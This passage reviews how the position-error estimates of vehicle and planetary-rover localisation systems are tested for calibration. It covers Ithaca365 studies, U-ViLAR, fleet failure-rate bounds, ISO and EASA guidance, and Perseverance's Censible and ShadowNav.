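In *Ithaca365*, Diaz-Ruiz, Xia and colleagues (2022) describe a dataset built for such comparisons. They drove the same 15 km loop 40 times over a year and a half, in sun, cloud, rain and snow and at night. The loop includes a university campus, a town centre, a highway and rural roads. Because the route repeats, the same junction appears in every condition. If the snowy drives had been only on country roads and the sunny ones only in town, a difference in coverage could have come from either the weather or the place.

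The reference position came from a satellite receiver with two antennas, an inertial sensor and a paid correction service. A network time protocol synchronised the reference system's clock with the cameras and laser scanners.

*Real-time Kinematic Ground Truth for the Oxford RobotCar Dataset* (2020) adds accurate reference positions to about 80 of more than 100 drives around a 10 km route in Oxford. The reference positions for seven of these drives were withheld for a planned benchmark, so that developers could not tune their systems on them.

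Satellite references fail in tunnels, so *RTS-GT* (2023) used robotic total stations, surveying instruments that track a reflector on the vehicle. The tunnel runs total only about 4 km because the instruments need a clear line of sight to the reflector.

A sound test uses separate drives for each stage:

1. Drive the route to build the map or the database of stored images.
2. Drive it again, in the expected mix of conditions, to fit the error estimates.
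3. Freeze the software and drive it a third time to measure coverage.
4. Report the results separately for each kind of weather, light and road.

Training and test data from separate drives can still cover the same places. A place-recognition system needs stored images of every road it will use, but its error model could be trained on one half of the loop and tested on the other. Diaz-Ruiz and colleagues split data by location in this way for a different task, recognising the road surface, and chose test locations that were not visible from the training ones. The two localisation studies below split the data only by drive, so they do not show whether the error estimates would hold on an unfamiliar road.

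### Predicting error from the number of matches

Chen, Monica and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Uncertainty Quantification of Prediction Models with Application to Visual Localization*, used nine stored Ithaca365 drives, three each from sun, night and snow. For every new image, their place-recognition system picks the stored image that shares the most keypoints with it. Fewer matches usually mean a larger error, so they turned the number of matches into an error estimate:

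1. They took one stored drive and located each of its images using the other stored drives.
2. They sorted the results into bins by number of matches, such as 0 to 200 and 200 to 400.
3. For each bin, they recorded the distance within which a given share of the errors fell, and a covariance for the car's forward and sideways directions.
4. They repeated this for every stored drive, because 300 matches at night do not imply the same error as 300 in sunshine.

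During operation, the system counts the matches and looks up the error in the table. The network does not change and needs no further training.

The test used one further drive in each condition, with about 10,000 images per drive. The images were about a metre apart, so a stop at a traffic light did not add hundreds of images of the same view. For single images, Chen and colleagues' plots show observed coverage close to the nominal value at every level in all three conditions.

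They then passed the positions and covariances to a Kalman-type filter that assumes constant speed and turning rate. Each entry in the table gives the mean position error, then the share of errors within three stated standard deviations:

| Source of the covariance | Sun | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.79 m, 84.7% | 7.44 m, 71.0% | 1.50 m, 69.8% |
| One constant per condition | 0.77 m, 92.3% | 8.43 m, 78.9% | 1.30 m, 79.6% |
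| Number of matches | 0.57 m, 97.4% | 3.08 m, 98.6% | 0.81 m, 95.9% |

Chen and colleagues used the same position measurements with the constant covariance and the match-based covariance. They had also tuned the constant separately for each weather condition, so the improvement came from telling good images from bad ones within the same condition.

They compare these shares with 68%, 95% and 99.7%, which are the correct values for a single coordinate. In two dimensions, an ellipse drawn at *k* standard deviations contains a share $1-e^{-k^2/2}$ of Gaussian errors, which is lower:

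| Size of the ellipse | Correct share | Sun | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 39.3% | 62.2% | 75.9% | 55.4% |
| 2 standard deviations | 86.5% | 91.4% | 94.6% | 86.4% |
| 3 standard deviations | 98.9% | 97.4% | 98.6% | 95.9% |

Judged by the correct values, the filter was underconfident about typical errors and overconfident about large ones. In snow, 4.1% of the errors lay outside the largest ellipse, compared with the expected 1.1%. Heavy-tailed errors produce this pattern, and Chen and colleagues found that the localiser's errors were Gaussian only in sunny weather with many matches.

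The tails also made innovation gates dangerous. In snow, a gate meant to reject 1% of measurements rejected 33%, and the mean error rose from 0.81 m to 223 m. A 2.5% gate rejected 82%, and the mean error reached 8 km. After a few rejections, the filter's constant-speed prediction drifts off the road, and the gate then rejects correct measurements too. Chen and colleagues recommend using no gate and relying on the covariance to reduce the weight of bad images.

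### Adding scene content and a mixture of Gaussians

The number of matches can be misleading, because keypoints on the car ahead may match well but give no information about the location. Wu and Campbell therefore also gave a small network each match's pixel position in both images, its matching score and the type of object it lies on, such as a building or a vehicle. A separate pretrained network supplied the object types. The small network outputs either one Gaussian or a mixture of three, all centred on the estimated position.

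A mixture of Gaussians suits a localiser that is usually right and occasionally far off, because it can represent both groups of errors correctly. Suppose 95% of errors have a standard deviation of 1 m on each axis and the other 5% have a standard deviation of 20 m. A single Gaussian with the correct overall variance has a standard deviation of 4.6 m on each axis. Its one-standard-deviation circle would contain 95% of the errors, compared with 39% if the errors were Gaussian, and 4% would lie outside its three-standard-deviation circle, compared with 1.1%.

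Wu and Campbell used three stored drives instead of nine, one per condition, with three more for training and three for testing. With fewer stored images to choose from, the average error before filtering was 2.7 m in sun, 25.6 m at night and 5.9 m in snow. They ran the mixture in two ways, merged into a single covariance for an ordinary filter and kept as three Gaussians in a filter that can handle them. The table gives the mean error after filtering and the share of errors within the outermost stated bound, without a gate:

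| Error model | Sun | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of matches | 0.81 m, 94.0% | 14.2 m, 86.8% | 1.75 m, 92.1% |
| One Gaussian | 0.67 m, 85.9% | 14.2 m, 86.9% | 1.49 m, 77.8% |
| Three Gaussians, merged | 0.60 m, 85.8% | 2.76 m, 94.7% | 0.87 m, 81.8% |
| Three Gaussians, separate | 0.73 m, 94.2% | 8.81 m, 97.7% | 1.60 m, 92.3% |

The merged mixture gave the most accurate positions in every condition, and at night it cut the error to a fifth. But its calibration was worse than the older match-based model's in sun and snow. In sun, 14% of its errors fell outside an ellipse that should exclude only 1.1%, compared with 6% for the older model.

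The last row is not directly comparable with the others because it uses a different region. Wu and Campbell replaced the ellipse with a bound calculated along the direction of each error, which gives a larger region if the uncertainty is elongated. With only one Gaussian, both filters had the same mean error of 0.672 m in sun, so they probably had the same covariances too, but coverage was 85.9% with the ellipse and 96.5% with the directional bound.

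When coverage is measured with that larger region throughout, using three Gaussians instead of one raised it from 92.9% to 97.7% at night, but lowered it from 96.5% to 94.2% in sun and from 94.0% to 92.3% in snow. The plots of single-image errors support the mixture over a constant covariance and the match-based model at night and in snow, but they do not include a learned single Gaussian. The evidence for three Gaussians over one is therefore strong for the night drive and mixed for the others.

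Wu and Campbell also built a gate from the mixture. In snow at the 1% setting, the mean error was 0.87 m with this gate and 1.61 m with the ordinary one. At night, the 2.5% setting still led to a mean error of 89 m.

A direct pose regressor with its own uncertainty estimates, trained on the same three stored drives for comparison, had an average error of between 2.7 and 2.9 km. A point chosen at random on a circular 15 km loop would be wrong by about 3.0 km on average, so the regressor had learned almost nothing about location. Its outermost bound contained only 4–6% of the errors after filtering.

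Both studies tested only one drive in each condition. The 10,000 images from a snowy drive share one snowfall, one state of the road and one day's satellite reference, so the effect of snow cannot be separated from the effect of that particular day. The stored and test locations both come from the same kind of satellite reference, so each measured error includes the reference errors of two drives.

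### U-ViLAR and its fleet tests

A system from the Chinese technology company Baidu is closer to the accuracy that lane-keeping needs. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *U-ViLAR*, match a view from above, computed from the car's cameras, to a detailed road map or to OpenStreetMap. The network divides the possible lateral, longitudinal and heading corrections into bins and outputs a probability for each bin. Its uncertainty estimate is the entropy of these probabilities:

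$$U=-\sum_n p_n\log p_n$$

Entropy is zero if one bin has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads out.

On Baidu's own road recordings with a detailed map, the root-mean-square error from a single set of images was 0.136 m laterally and 0.322 m longitudinally. The starting pose was off by at most 2 m and 2° on each axis, to simulate satellite positioning error.

The evidence for Li and colleagues' uncertainty estimate is a plot of one clip from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. They describe a positive correlation between uncertainty and error, and both were high on one stretch where the road gave little information about position along it. They don't report coverage or a correlation coefficient. The plot suggests that stated and actual errors rise together, but this is not evidence of calibration.

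Entropy also has no units of length, so someone must convert it before a filter or planner can use it. The supplement to *U-ViLAR* (2025) multiplies it by a constant and uses the result as the measurement variance. This cannot be right over a wide range of errors. For a Gaussian with standard deviation σ and bins of width Δ,

$$U\approx\log\frac{4.13\,\sigma}{\Delta}$$

With bins of 5 cm, raising σ from 0.1 m to 1 m increases the entropy from 2.1 to 4.4. The filter's variance would therefore only double, when it should grow a hundredfold.

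Even so, the uncertainty helped the filter. Filtering with a fixed variance reduced the mean lateral error from 0.110 m to 0.086 m, and the entropy-based variance reduced it further to 0.076 m. With the entropy-based variance, the root-mean-square lateral error was 0.090 m, which is within the 0.10 m standard deviation that the freeway requirement allows. That requirement also assumes Gaussian tails out to 5.73 standard deviations, and the published averages don't show how often errors of that size occur.

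Baidu's recordings cover more than 30 cities and over 500,000 frames, of which 100,000 are for testing. Li and colleagues write that the model has undergone "rigorous testing on large-scale autonomous driving fleets" and performed stably. They do not give the number of cars, the distance driven or the number of failures, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate for the fleet tests.

### How many hours a rare failure takes

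Suppose a fleet drives *n* hours without a dangerous position error. If failures occur independently at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none is

$$P(\text{no failures})=e^{-\lambda n}$$

This equals 5% when λ*n* is 3.0. If the true rate were higher than 3/*n*, there would have been at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the rate.

To show a rate below one failure per ten million hours, a fleet must therefore drive about 30 million hours without a failure. A thousand cars driving ten hours a day would take eight years. If one failure occurs during the test, the requirement rises to 47 million hours. Reid and colleagues derived a stricter localisation target of one failure per 100 million hours, which the same fleet would need 82 failure-free years to demonstrate.

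A system that only just meets its target, with a true rate of exactly one failure per ten million hours, has a 5% chance of passing this test by running for 30 million hours without a failure. For an even chance of passing, its true failure rate must be about a quarter of the target.

The hours also have to come from independent situations, and driving hours often do not. If a map error misleads the localiser at one junction, driving a thousand cars elsewhere will not reveal it. A storm can cause failures in many cars on the same day. The formula for averaging correlated position fixes gives a rough idea of the effect. If the hours fall into groups of 1,000 and any two hours in a group have a correlation of 0.01, the fleet needs eleven times as many hours, or 330 million.

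Counting frames makes the problem worse. The three test drives in Chen and colleagues' study contain about 30,000 images. If the images were independent and none showed a dangerous error, the bound would be one failure in 10,000 images. But the drives cover 45 km, which takes little more than an hour at 40 km/h, so the bound is about three failures per hour.

The result applies only to the software and the mix of conditions in the test. If snow makes up 2% of the 30 million hours, the bound for snow alone is fifty times weaker. A retrained network may fail in new places, so its developer has to justify counting the old hours. The fleet also needs a reference that can reveal failures even where satellite reception is poor.

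### Tail models, fault injection and simulation

**Tail models.** A developer can fit a distribution to the largest observed errors and extrapolate to rarer ones, but the result depends on the type of distribution chosen. Suppose one error in 1,000 exceeds 1 m and one in 10,000 exceeds 1.5 m. An exponential tail and a power-law tail can both fit these two observations exactly. Under the exponential, one error in 100 million exceeds 3.5 m. Under the power law, one in 100 million exceeds 7.6 m, and errors above 3.5 m are 81 times as frequent.

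In the Cornell results, 2.3% of night-time errors lay outside the mixture's outermost bound, which should have missed about 1% at most. A fitted tail that is wrong by a factor of two or more at one in 100 offers little support for a figure of one in 100 million. Extrapolation also assumes that the rarest errors have the same cause as the moderately large ones. A localiser that confuses two identical streets makes errors of hundreds of metres, which cannot be predicted from its ordinary errors.

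**Fault injection.** A developer can create faults on purpose and count how many the system handles safely. The rate of dangerous failures is then a product:

$$\text{failures per hour}=\text{faults per hour}\times P(\text{not handled}\mid\text{fault})$$

If a fault occurs once every 1,000 hours and the system mishandles one fault in 10,000, it fails once every ten million hours. It is feasible to bound both rates. Bounding the fault rate takes a few thousand hours of driving, and bounding the mishandling rate takes 30,000 independent injected faults without a failure.

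Chen and colleagues tested a simple version by heavily blurring about 5% of the images along chosen stretches of the route. With the constant covariance, the filter's mean error rose to 107–121 m. With the match-based covariance, the mean error was 3.4 m in sun, 7.7 m at night and 3.4 m in snow. Replacing the blur with random black and white pixels gave similar results.

Overall coverage hardly changed, but most images were still clean. At night, the share of errors within the largest ellipse fell from 98.6% to 97.2%. If coverage on the clean images stayed the same, coverage on the corrupted ones must have been about 70%.

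Blur is also an easy fault for this method to handle, because it reduces the number of matches and so raises the estimated error. A repeating pattern can produce many matches in the wrong place, as on the ceiling that Ferranti and colleagues photographed, and the table would then give a small error. The product formula holds only if the injected faults resemble the real ones, including those nobody has thought of.

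A simulator can produce 30 million hours of driving without a car on the road, but the 3/*n* bound applies to the simulated world. If the simulator leaves out a fault that occurs once in a million real hours, it can run for 30 million hours without a failure even though the real failure rate is ten times the target.

Simulation is more convincing when it concentrates on conditions known to be difficult. If fog makes up 1% of driving and all failures occur in fog, 300,000 hours of simulated fog give the same bound as 30 million hours of ordinary driving. The developer must first show that the localiser makes the same errors in simulated fog as in real fog, and that its uncertainty estimates have the same coverage in both. This requires real drives in fog, but far fewer than testing without simulation would. The developer also needs evidence that clear weather causes no failures.

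Fault injection currently has the strongest case of the three, because it tests the real software and both factors can be measured. People still have to judge which faults to include.

### What road-vehicle standards require

Three ISO documents cover learned components in cars. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024), the ISO 26262 series deals with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 deals with functions that work as designed but are not good enough for the situation. A memory error that corrupts a covariance would fall under ISO 26262. A network that runs correctly but estimates its error at 0.10 m in fog, when the real error is 2 m, would fall under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both for AI and applies to series-production road vehicles other than mopeds.

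ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how accurate or well calibrated a network must be. According to its introduction, AI applications vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. Each developer instead writes an assurance argument, a structured case with evidence that the AI in a particular vehicle is safe.

As part of that argument, the document includes a clause on safety requirements "to manage uncertainty". Other clauses cover metrics and thresholds, the role of numerical targets, and how virtual tests compare with physical ones. The document also covers field data and periodic re-evaluation of the argument after release, which matters for a localiser whose maps go out of date.

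ISO's August 2024 draft lists calibration as one of several measures during training, alongside data augmentation and transfer learning. It appears in an informative annex, which offers guidance but sets no requirements. A developer who wants to use a 95% region or a protection level therefore has to choose and defend the coverage target, the conditions and the amount of test data.

### Aviation guidance in Europe and the United States

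The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has addressed uncertainty in learned components since at least 2021. Its *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* accepts that developers may not always be able to fully explain how a network works, and may need other ways to reduce the risk from "the inherent uncertainty of AI". Level 1 AI assists a person, and Level 2 AI works together with one.

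EASA's *CoDANN II*, a joint report with the company Daedalean, is closer to the problem of localisation. Its safety assessment has separate parts on inputs unlike the training data, on combining a network with a classical filter, and on estimating and validating uncertainty. A later EASA concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, describes the means of compliance that the agency expects to accept.

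EASA already applies its first two concept papers to certification, although they are not regulations. It does this through special conditions, which are extra requirements for a particular design.

In November 2025, EASA published a proposal for formal rules, NPA 2025-07, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). It covers Levels 1 and 2 and includes AI assurance, human factors and ethics. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

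The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles and planned work, but no calibration threshold for learned components.

EASA expects its proposed rules to maintain the current level of safety. A learned landing system would then presumably have to match the integrity of the instruments it replaces, and its developer would need evidence about errors far too rare to appear in an ordinary flight-test campaign.

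## Checking position uncertainty on planetary rovers

Planetary rovers make far fewer drives than road vehicles, and they have no satellite receiver to supply a reference position. The fullest record comes from Perseverance, which has explored Jezero Crater on Mars since 2021. Its software estimates the rover's position error during each drive, and mapping specialists on Earth then work out where the rover stopped.

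### How drift ends a drive

Before a long drive, planners mark safe and dangerous areas on an orbital map. During the drive, the rover's software shrinks the safe areas and enlarges the dangerous ones by the current position uncertainty, as Verma, Nash and colleagues (2024) explain in *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover*. The uncertainty starts at zero and grows until the rover gets a new position fix. On one drive of 655.8 m over three Martian days, it reached 32.92 m, about 5% of the distance.

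Suppose a corridor between two dangerous areas is 30 m wide. If each edge moves inwards by 5% of the distance driven, it has moved 15 m after 300 m, and the corridor closes. The rover then stops, even if it is in the middle. *Censible* (Nash, Dwight and colleagues, 2024) shows a real drive that ended early in a narrow corridor for this reason.

The rover then sends a panorama to Earth, where specialists match it to the orbital map by hand. According to NASA JPL, this can take a day or more. The delay hardly mattered for earlier rovers, which usually covered only tens of metres a day, but Perseverance has driven 699.9 m without human review.

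The 5% may be too cautious. *ShadowNav* (Atha, Swan and colleagues, 2024) puts the error of visual odometry on Mars rovers at 2–3% of the distance travelled. If an allowance of 3% were enough, the corridor would stay open for 500 m. But a safety radius has to cover more than the typical error, so this comparison does not show that 5% is too much. A coverage test could show whether it is, by checking how often the position measured by specialists falls within the stated radius. Each drive provides both, but no such test appears to be public.

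### Matching panoramas to orbital images

Mars Global Localization replaces the manual matching with an algorithm on the rover, called Censible. It works as follows:

1. The rover finds its heading from the Sun, which leaves only two unknown coordinates.
2. It takes a panorama, usually five pairs of stereo images. The software evens out their brightness and calculates the three-dimensional shape of the ground between 3 m and 40 m away.
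3. It projects the result onto a grid seen from above, with cells 25 cm wide, like those of the orbital image.
4. It compares this overhead view with the map at 57,600 positions, in a square that extends 30 m each way from the estimated position.
5. It fits a curved surface to the scores around the best match, which gives the position to a fraction of a cell.

The orbital image and the panorama show the ground in different light. Censible therefore compares each cell with its eight neighbours and records only which of the two is brighter, a method known as a census transform. Doubling the brightness of the whole image changes none of these comparisons. For a trial position (*x*, *y*), the score is

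$$S(x,y)=\sum_{i,j}H\big(D_{\text{map}}(x+i,y+j),\,D_{\text{rover}}(i,j)\big)+\alpha\sum_{i,j}\big(h_{\text{map}}(x+i,y+j)-h_{\text{rover}}(i,j)\big)^2$$

where *D* is the pattern of eight comparisons and *H* counts how many of them differ, ignoring missing data. The second sum compares heights *h*, measured from the average height of each patch, and α sets its weight. The lowest score wins.

No part of Censible is learned. Nash, Dwight and colleagues note that neural networks for this task often need large amounts of training data, and that their size is a problem for a rover with limited memory and a slow link to Earth. Censible's program takes up 744 KB, and a 200 m by 200 m map takes up 250 KB. Censible is the system operating on Mars, so it is the natural comparison for learned methods.

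The team tested it on all 264 panoramas available from the first two and a half years of the mission. An independent group of specialists had aligned each one to the orbital map by hand. The mission counts an error above 5 m as a failure.

| Way of comparing the images | Average error | Errors above 5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Census transform | 0.36 m | 0 of 264 |
| Cross-correlation of brightness | 24.97 m | 225 of 264 |
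| Mutual information | 24.33 m | 216 of 264 |

A random guess within the search square would be off by about 23 m on average if the true position were at the square's centre. The two older methods did no better on average, although they placed 15–18% of the panoramas within 5 m of their true positions.

NASA JPL gives an accuracy of about 0.25 m, which was roughly the most common error in the test and is also the width of one map cell. The specialists' positions are accurate only to about 0.5 m, so the test cannot show whether the algorithm's error is 0.25 m, 0.36 m or less. The specialists also used the same orbital map, so a shift in the map would not appear as an error. Such a shift is harmless for avoiding hazards marked on that map.

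### A failure rate from 264 stops

Censible located all 264 stops correctly. If these stops are independent and typical of future ones, the 3/*n* bound puts the failure rate below 1.1%, or one in 88, with 95% confidence. If the rate were that high, a rover taking 100 fixes would have a 68% chance of getting at least one position wrong. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 stops without a failure, or more than eight years at one fix per Martian day.

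The bound could be optimistic. All the panoramas come from one crater and one set of cameras, and the benchmark used every panorama available, which left none for a separate test. If the team also adjusted the algorithm's settings on these panoramas, the algorithm could do worse at new stops.

The number of failures also depends on the size of the search area. There were still no failures when the search extended 100 m each way, but there was one at 150 m. The average error rose from 0.36 m to 0.92 m while 99% of the errors stayed below 0.95 m, so the one failure must have been off by about 150 m.

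The published figures also allow a rough check of the rover's stated error after a fix, which was a radius of 1.5 m on its first operational use. A circle of that radius would have contained all 264 benchmark positions, as the largest error was 1.07 m. If ordinary errors are Gaussian and equally spread along both axes, the average error of 0.36 m corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.29 m per axis, and only about one error in 800,000 would exceed 1.5 m. The radius therefore looks cautious for ordinary errors. But the benchmark alone cannot rule out wrong matches at a rate of one in 88 stops, so the chance of a position outside the radius remains poorly known.

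Censible also calculates a confidence measure, the curvature of the fitted surface in its flattest direction. High curvature means that even a small shift would make the match much worse. Like the covariance from PnP, it describes only the area around one solution, so a second patch of ground that matches almost as well would not affect it. Nash, Dwight and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test calibration. They did not convert the curvature to metres or compare it with the actual errors.

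### Repeated runs and damaged memory

Perseverance's main computer is too slow for this much image processing, so the algorithm runs on a commercial processor that the rover had used to communicate with the Ingenuity helicopter. This processor is more than 100 times faster, but it has no special protection against radiation. In *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*, Nash, Verma and colleagues cite a simulation in which radiation would corrupt about 4,300 bits of the processor's memory per day, with no automatic correction.

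The rover therefore runs the calculation twice, restarts the processor in between to clear its memory, and compares the results on the main computer. At first, the results had to be identical. In January 2025, two runs on Mars differed by 1 mm, and the software rejected both.

The cause was probably weak memory bits. This type of memory stores each bit as an electric charge and normally refreshes it every 64 milliseconds. Years of radiation make some cells leak their charge before the next refresh. In tests during June and July 2025, the team wrote known patterns into the memory, read them back after up to 30 seconds, and found between 15 and 27 faulty bits. A new program reserves the affected parts of the memory so that the localisation software cannot use them.

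New weak bits kept appearing, so the team also relaxed the comparison. Most of the memory stores pixel brightness, and one wrong pixel typically moves the position by less than 1 cm. The rover now accepts two results if their positions and stated uncertainties agree to within 10 cm, which is small compared with the radius of 1.5 m.

The first operational use was on 2 February 2026, after an autonomous drive of 159 m. The first run failed because one image was corrupted, and the next two gave identical answers. The rover moved its estimated position by 1.27 m and reduced the stated radius from 8.4 m to 1.5 m. The second use, on 16 February, followed a drive of 36 m and corrected the position by 35 cm.

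Before the February 2 fix, the stated uncertainty radius was 8.4 m, more than six times the 1.27 m correction. If 8.4 m were a calibrated 95% radius, an error of 1.27 m or less would occur only about 7% of the time. This is weak evidence of underconfidence, because it comes from one drive and Nash, Verma and colleagues do not state what probability the radius represents.

Repeating the run detects only computing errors, because both runs use the same images and map and would produce the same wrong match. Other checks reject a fix if its confidence is too low or if it would move the estimated position too far. The limit on movement must allow for the drift that the fix is meant to correct, so after a long drive a wrong match 20 m away could pass. If the rover rejects a fix, it can wait for operators on Earth, which takes time but is safe. Accepting a wrong fix is worse, because the rover then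 has the wrong position and the software also shrinks the margins around hazards.

### ShadowNav: finding craters in the dark

Endurance, a proposed NASA rover, would drive 2,000 km across the Moon, about 70% of it at night, while keeping its position error below 10 m. If its odometry drifted by 2% of the distance driven, the error would reach 10 m after 500 m. ShadowNav is meant to correct the position about every 300 m using a stereo camera and a lamp. It detects the near rim of a crater by the sudden jump in measured distance there. This step uses conventional stereo matching, not a trained network.

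A particle filter then estimates the position. It holds many possible positions, called particles, and updates them in a loop:

1. It moves every particle by the distance from odometry, plus random noise.
2. For each particle, it calculates where the detected rim would lie on the orbital map if the rover were there.
3. It measures the average distance $\bar d$, in metres, from the detected points to the nearest mapped rim, and multiplies the particle's weight by

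$$Q=\min\left(1,\frac1{\bar d}\right)$$

4. When a few particles hold most of the weight, it draws a new set, with more copies of the heavy ones.

The spread of the particles could serve as an estimate of the position error, but Atha and colleagues tested only accuracy and did not compare the spread with the actual error. The standard deviations in their results measure how much the final error varied over repeated runs.

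The spread of the particles probably understates the uncertainty in the rover's position, because *Q* is a score, not a probability derived from the camera's errors, and the filter multiplies the scores as if every image were independent. A particle 2 m from the best fit has twice the weight of one 4 m away after one image, and 1,024 times the weight after ten. If all ten images show the same crater and its position on the map is wrong, the particles will gather around the wrong place.

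One simulated result suggests that the final position estimates shared an offset of about 5 m. In 30 runs on a route that circled two craters completely, the final error averaged 5.18 m with a standard deviation of 0.84 m, although the odometry drifted in a random direction each time. Gaussian errors centred on the true position, with the same average size, would have had a standard deviation of about 2.7 m. The errors could also have pointed in different directions and happened to be similar in size, but this is less likely.

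The path around the crater also affects accuracy. The table combines three simulated locations, with 30 runs each and 2% drift:

| Path past the crater | Average error | Largest error | Errors above 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.3 m | 11.6 m | 66% |
| Half circle | 3.3 m | 9.1 m | 17% |
| Full circle | 3.5 m | 10.4 m | 27% |

Atha and colleagues also recorded images on moonless nights in a field of artificial craters at Cinder Lakes in Arizona. On nine routes of 280–568 m, again with 2% drift, the average error ranged from 1.9 m to 4.8 m, and no error exceeded 8.5 m. They then replayed one route five times to simulate a drive of 4.4 km. The average error rose to 13 m, and the largest was 57 m.

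The craters on the replayed route were about 400 m apart, so odometry added about 8 m of error (2%) between them. Together with a few metres of error left over from the previous fix, the total could exceed 10 m, and the filter could not reliably find the next crater. With 1% drift, the filter kept track of the rover's position in every run.

The rover might not detect that its localisation had failed, a problem Atha and colleagues leave to future work. For Endurance, detecting such failures may matter more than lowering the average error, since the rover could stop if it detected that its position estimate was 57 m off.

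### Learned methods for the Moon

Three studies use trained networks for at least part of localisation. *Lunar Rover Localization Using Craters as Landmarks* (Matthies, Daftry and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to find craters. *LunarLoc* (Thomas, Galliath and colleagues, 2025) used an existing network to outline boulders. *Globally Localizing Lunar Rover in Pixels via Graph Alignment* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to match rover images to satellite images. All three studies measured accuracy, but none tested calibration.

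| Study | Test data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Matthies and colleagues | Simulated images of craters 5–20 m wide | Over 75% of craters found at every sun height |
| Thomas and colleagues | Five pairs of simulated drives | Error of 0.1–1.8 cm |
| Chen, Yang and colleagues | 1,350 simulated images | Average error of 0.32 m |
| | 3,000 simulated images of the south pole | Average error of 3.63 m |
| | 52 real images from the Yutu-2 rover | Average error of 2.93 m, or 1.68 m with panoramas |

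The crater-detection network learned from 1,000 labelled Apollo photographs. It draws a box around each crater but does not yet give the crater's position on the ground, so it has no position error to calibrate. Two conventional detectors, based on lidar and stereo images, do give positions. In simulation, three standard deviations of their errors were 0.3–1.9 m for lidar and 1.0–4.5 m for stereo, depending on crater size. These figures summarise the errors afterwards, and the detectors do not output an error estimate for each crater. Matthies and colleagues estimate that a complete system would keep the rover's position error within 5 m at three standard deviations.

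**Boulders.** *LunarLoc* maps boulders and compares the map with one from an earlier drive. It looks for the largest set of boulders whose distances from one another agree in both maps, then calculates the shift and rotation that align them. Boulders make good landmarks because changes in light do not affect these distances. However, both maps come from the same simulated site, which is 27 m wide and has 386 rocks, and the simulated cameras have no distortion. The reference map also comes from a rover rather than from orbit, so the result is not comparable with Censible's 0.36 m. It applies to a rover returning to a work site it has already mapped.

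**Graph alignment.** The third method picks up to 256 distinctive points in the rover's image, such as rocks and crater rims, and uses measured depth to place them in three dimensions. Many lunar rocks look the same, but their arrangement is more distinctive. For each possible rover position, the method projects the whole arrangement onto the satellite image and calculates a similarity score $L_k$. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

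$$P_k=\frac{e^{\,cL_k}}{\sum_j e^{\,cL_j}}$$

The network learns the number *c*, which controls how sharply the probability concentrates on the best positions. These probabilities are close to what a planner needs, because they could show two separate places that look alike. But Chen, Yang and colleagues use only the most likely position, which does not depend on *c*. All their published errors would therefore be the same even if *c* were ten times too large, which would make the method extremely overconfident.

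The training loss printed in the paper leaves out *c*, possibly because of a misprint, so the value of *c* needs checking. The scores lie between −1 and 1, so with *c* = 1 the best position could be at most 7.4 times as probable as the worst. A simple coverage test would be to add up the probabilities of the positions for each image, starting with the most probable, until they reach 95%, then check whether the true position is among those counted.

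There are too few real images for a reliable test. Chen, Yang and colleagues adapted the network with 176 images from Yutu-2, a Chinese rover on the far side of the Moon, and tested it on 52 others. They sensibly kept the last two of the rover's 11 stops for testing, so that the network could not interpolate between familiar places. But all 52 test images come from those two stops, so the panorama result may rest on only two positions. If each stop counts as one independent case, two successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%.

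### Obstacles to a calibration test

Real lunar images with known positions are scarce. Matthies and colleagues had more than 1,300 stereo pairs from two Chinese missions, but nobody had finished labelling the craters or aligning the images with orbital ones, so they could judge the results on real images only by eye. *Learning Cross-view Correspondences for Geo-localization on Planetary Surfaces* (2026) describes its results as preliminary because its dataset is still changing.

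Simulated images come with exact positions, but error estimates fitted to them may not apply elsewhere. The graph-alignment method's average error was 11 times larger on the simulated south pole than on its simulated training terrain. A few large misses at the edge of the satellite image account for part of the increase, but a constant error estimate taken from the training terrain would still be much too small at the simulated pole. The real Moon could differ from both simulations.

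Orbital maps have their own errors. Satellite images of the Moon typically have pixels of 0.5 m or more, and the Yutu-2 test used pixels of 1.4 m. A misplaced crater shifts every position fix that depends on it. Maps of small craters are also incomplete. The European Space Agency's *Spot the craters* (2026) reports that no high-quality public database of small craters exists. The agency trained a network on craters that players had marked in a computer game, and the network found 3,192 possible craters in one patch of about 1.6 km².

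At that density, a circle of radius 10 m contains 0.6 craters on average, and one of radius 33 m contains about seven. A rover with a large position uncertainty therefore has to pick the right crater from several candidates. If the estimated uncertainty is too small, the right crater may not be among the candidates.

Shadows change the errors from one hour to the next. In simulations by Matthies and colleagues, the network found fewer craters when the sun was low, and it did worst with the sun directly behind the camera, where shadows are hidden and contrast is poor. In ShadowNav's simulations, stereo matching failed for 4% of nearby pixels with a lamp 0.2 m below the camera and for 74% with it 0.2 m above. An error model fitted with one lamp position could be wrong for the other.

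### Desert tests and ESA's challenge

Tests at sites on Earth that resemble the Moon or Mars give researchers real camera images and an accurate reference position. At Cinder Lakes, a navigation unit attached to the cameras supplied both the reference position and the heading. A lunar rover would instead get its heading from a star camera, to within about 0.02°. An error of that size shifts the estimated position of a crater rim 20 m away by less than 1 cm, so testing without a star camera hardly affects the result.

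The simulated drift is a bigger limitation. Atha and colleagues added a fixed percentage of error to the true movement and extended some routes with stretches that had no images. The test therefore measured how well crater sightings correct an assumed drift, not how odometry behaves on loose soil, where wheel slip could cause larger errors on some slopes than on others. Checking calibration would also require recording the spread of the filter's particles at each stop.

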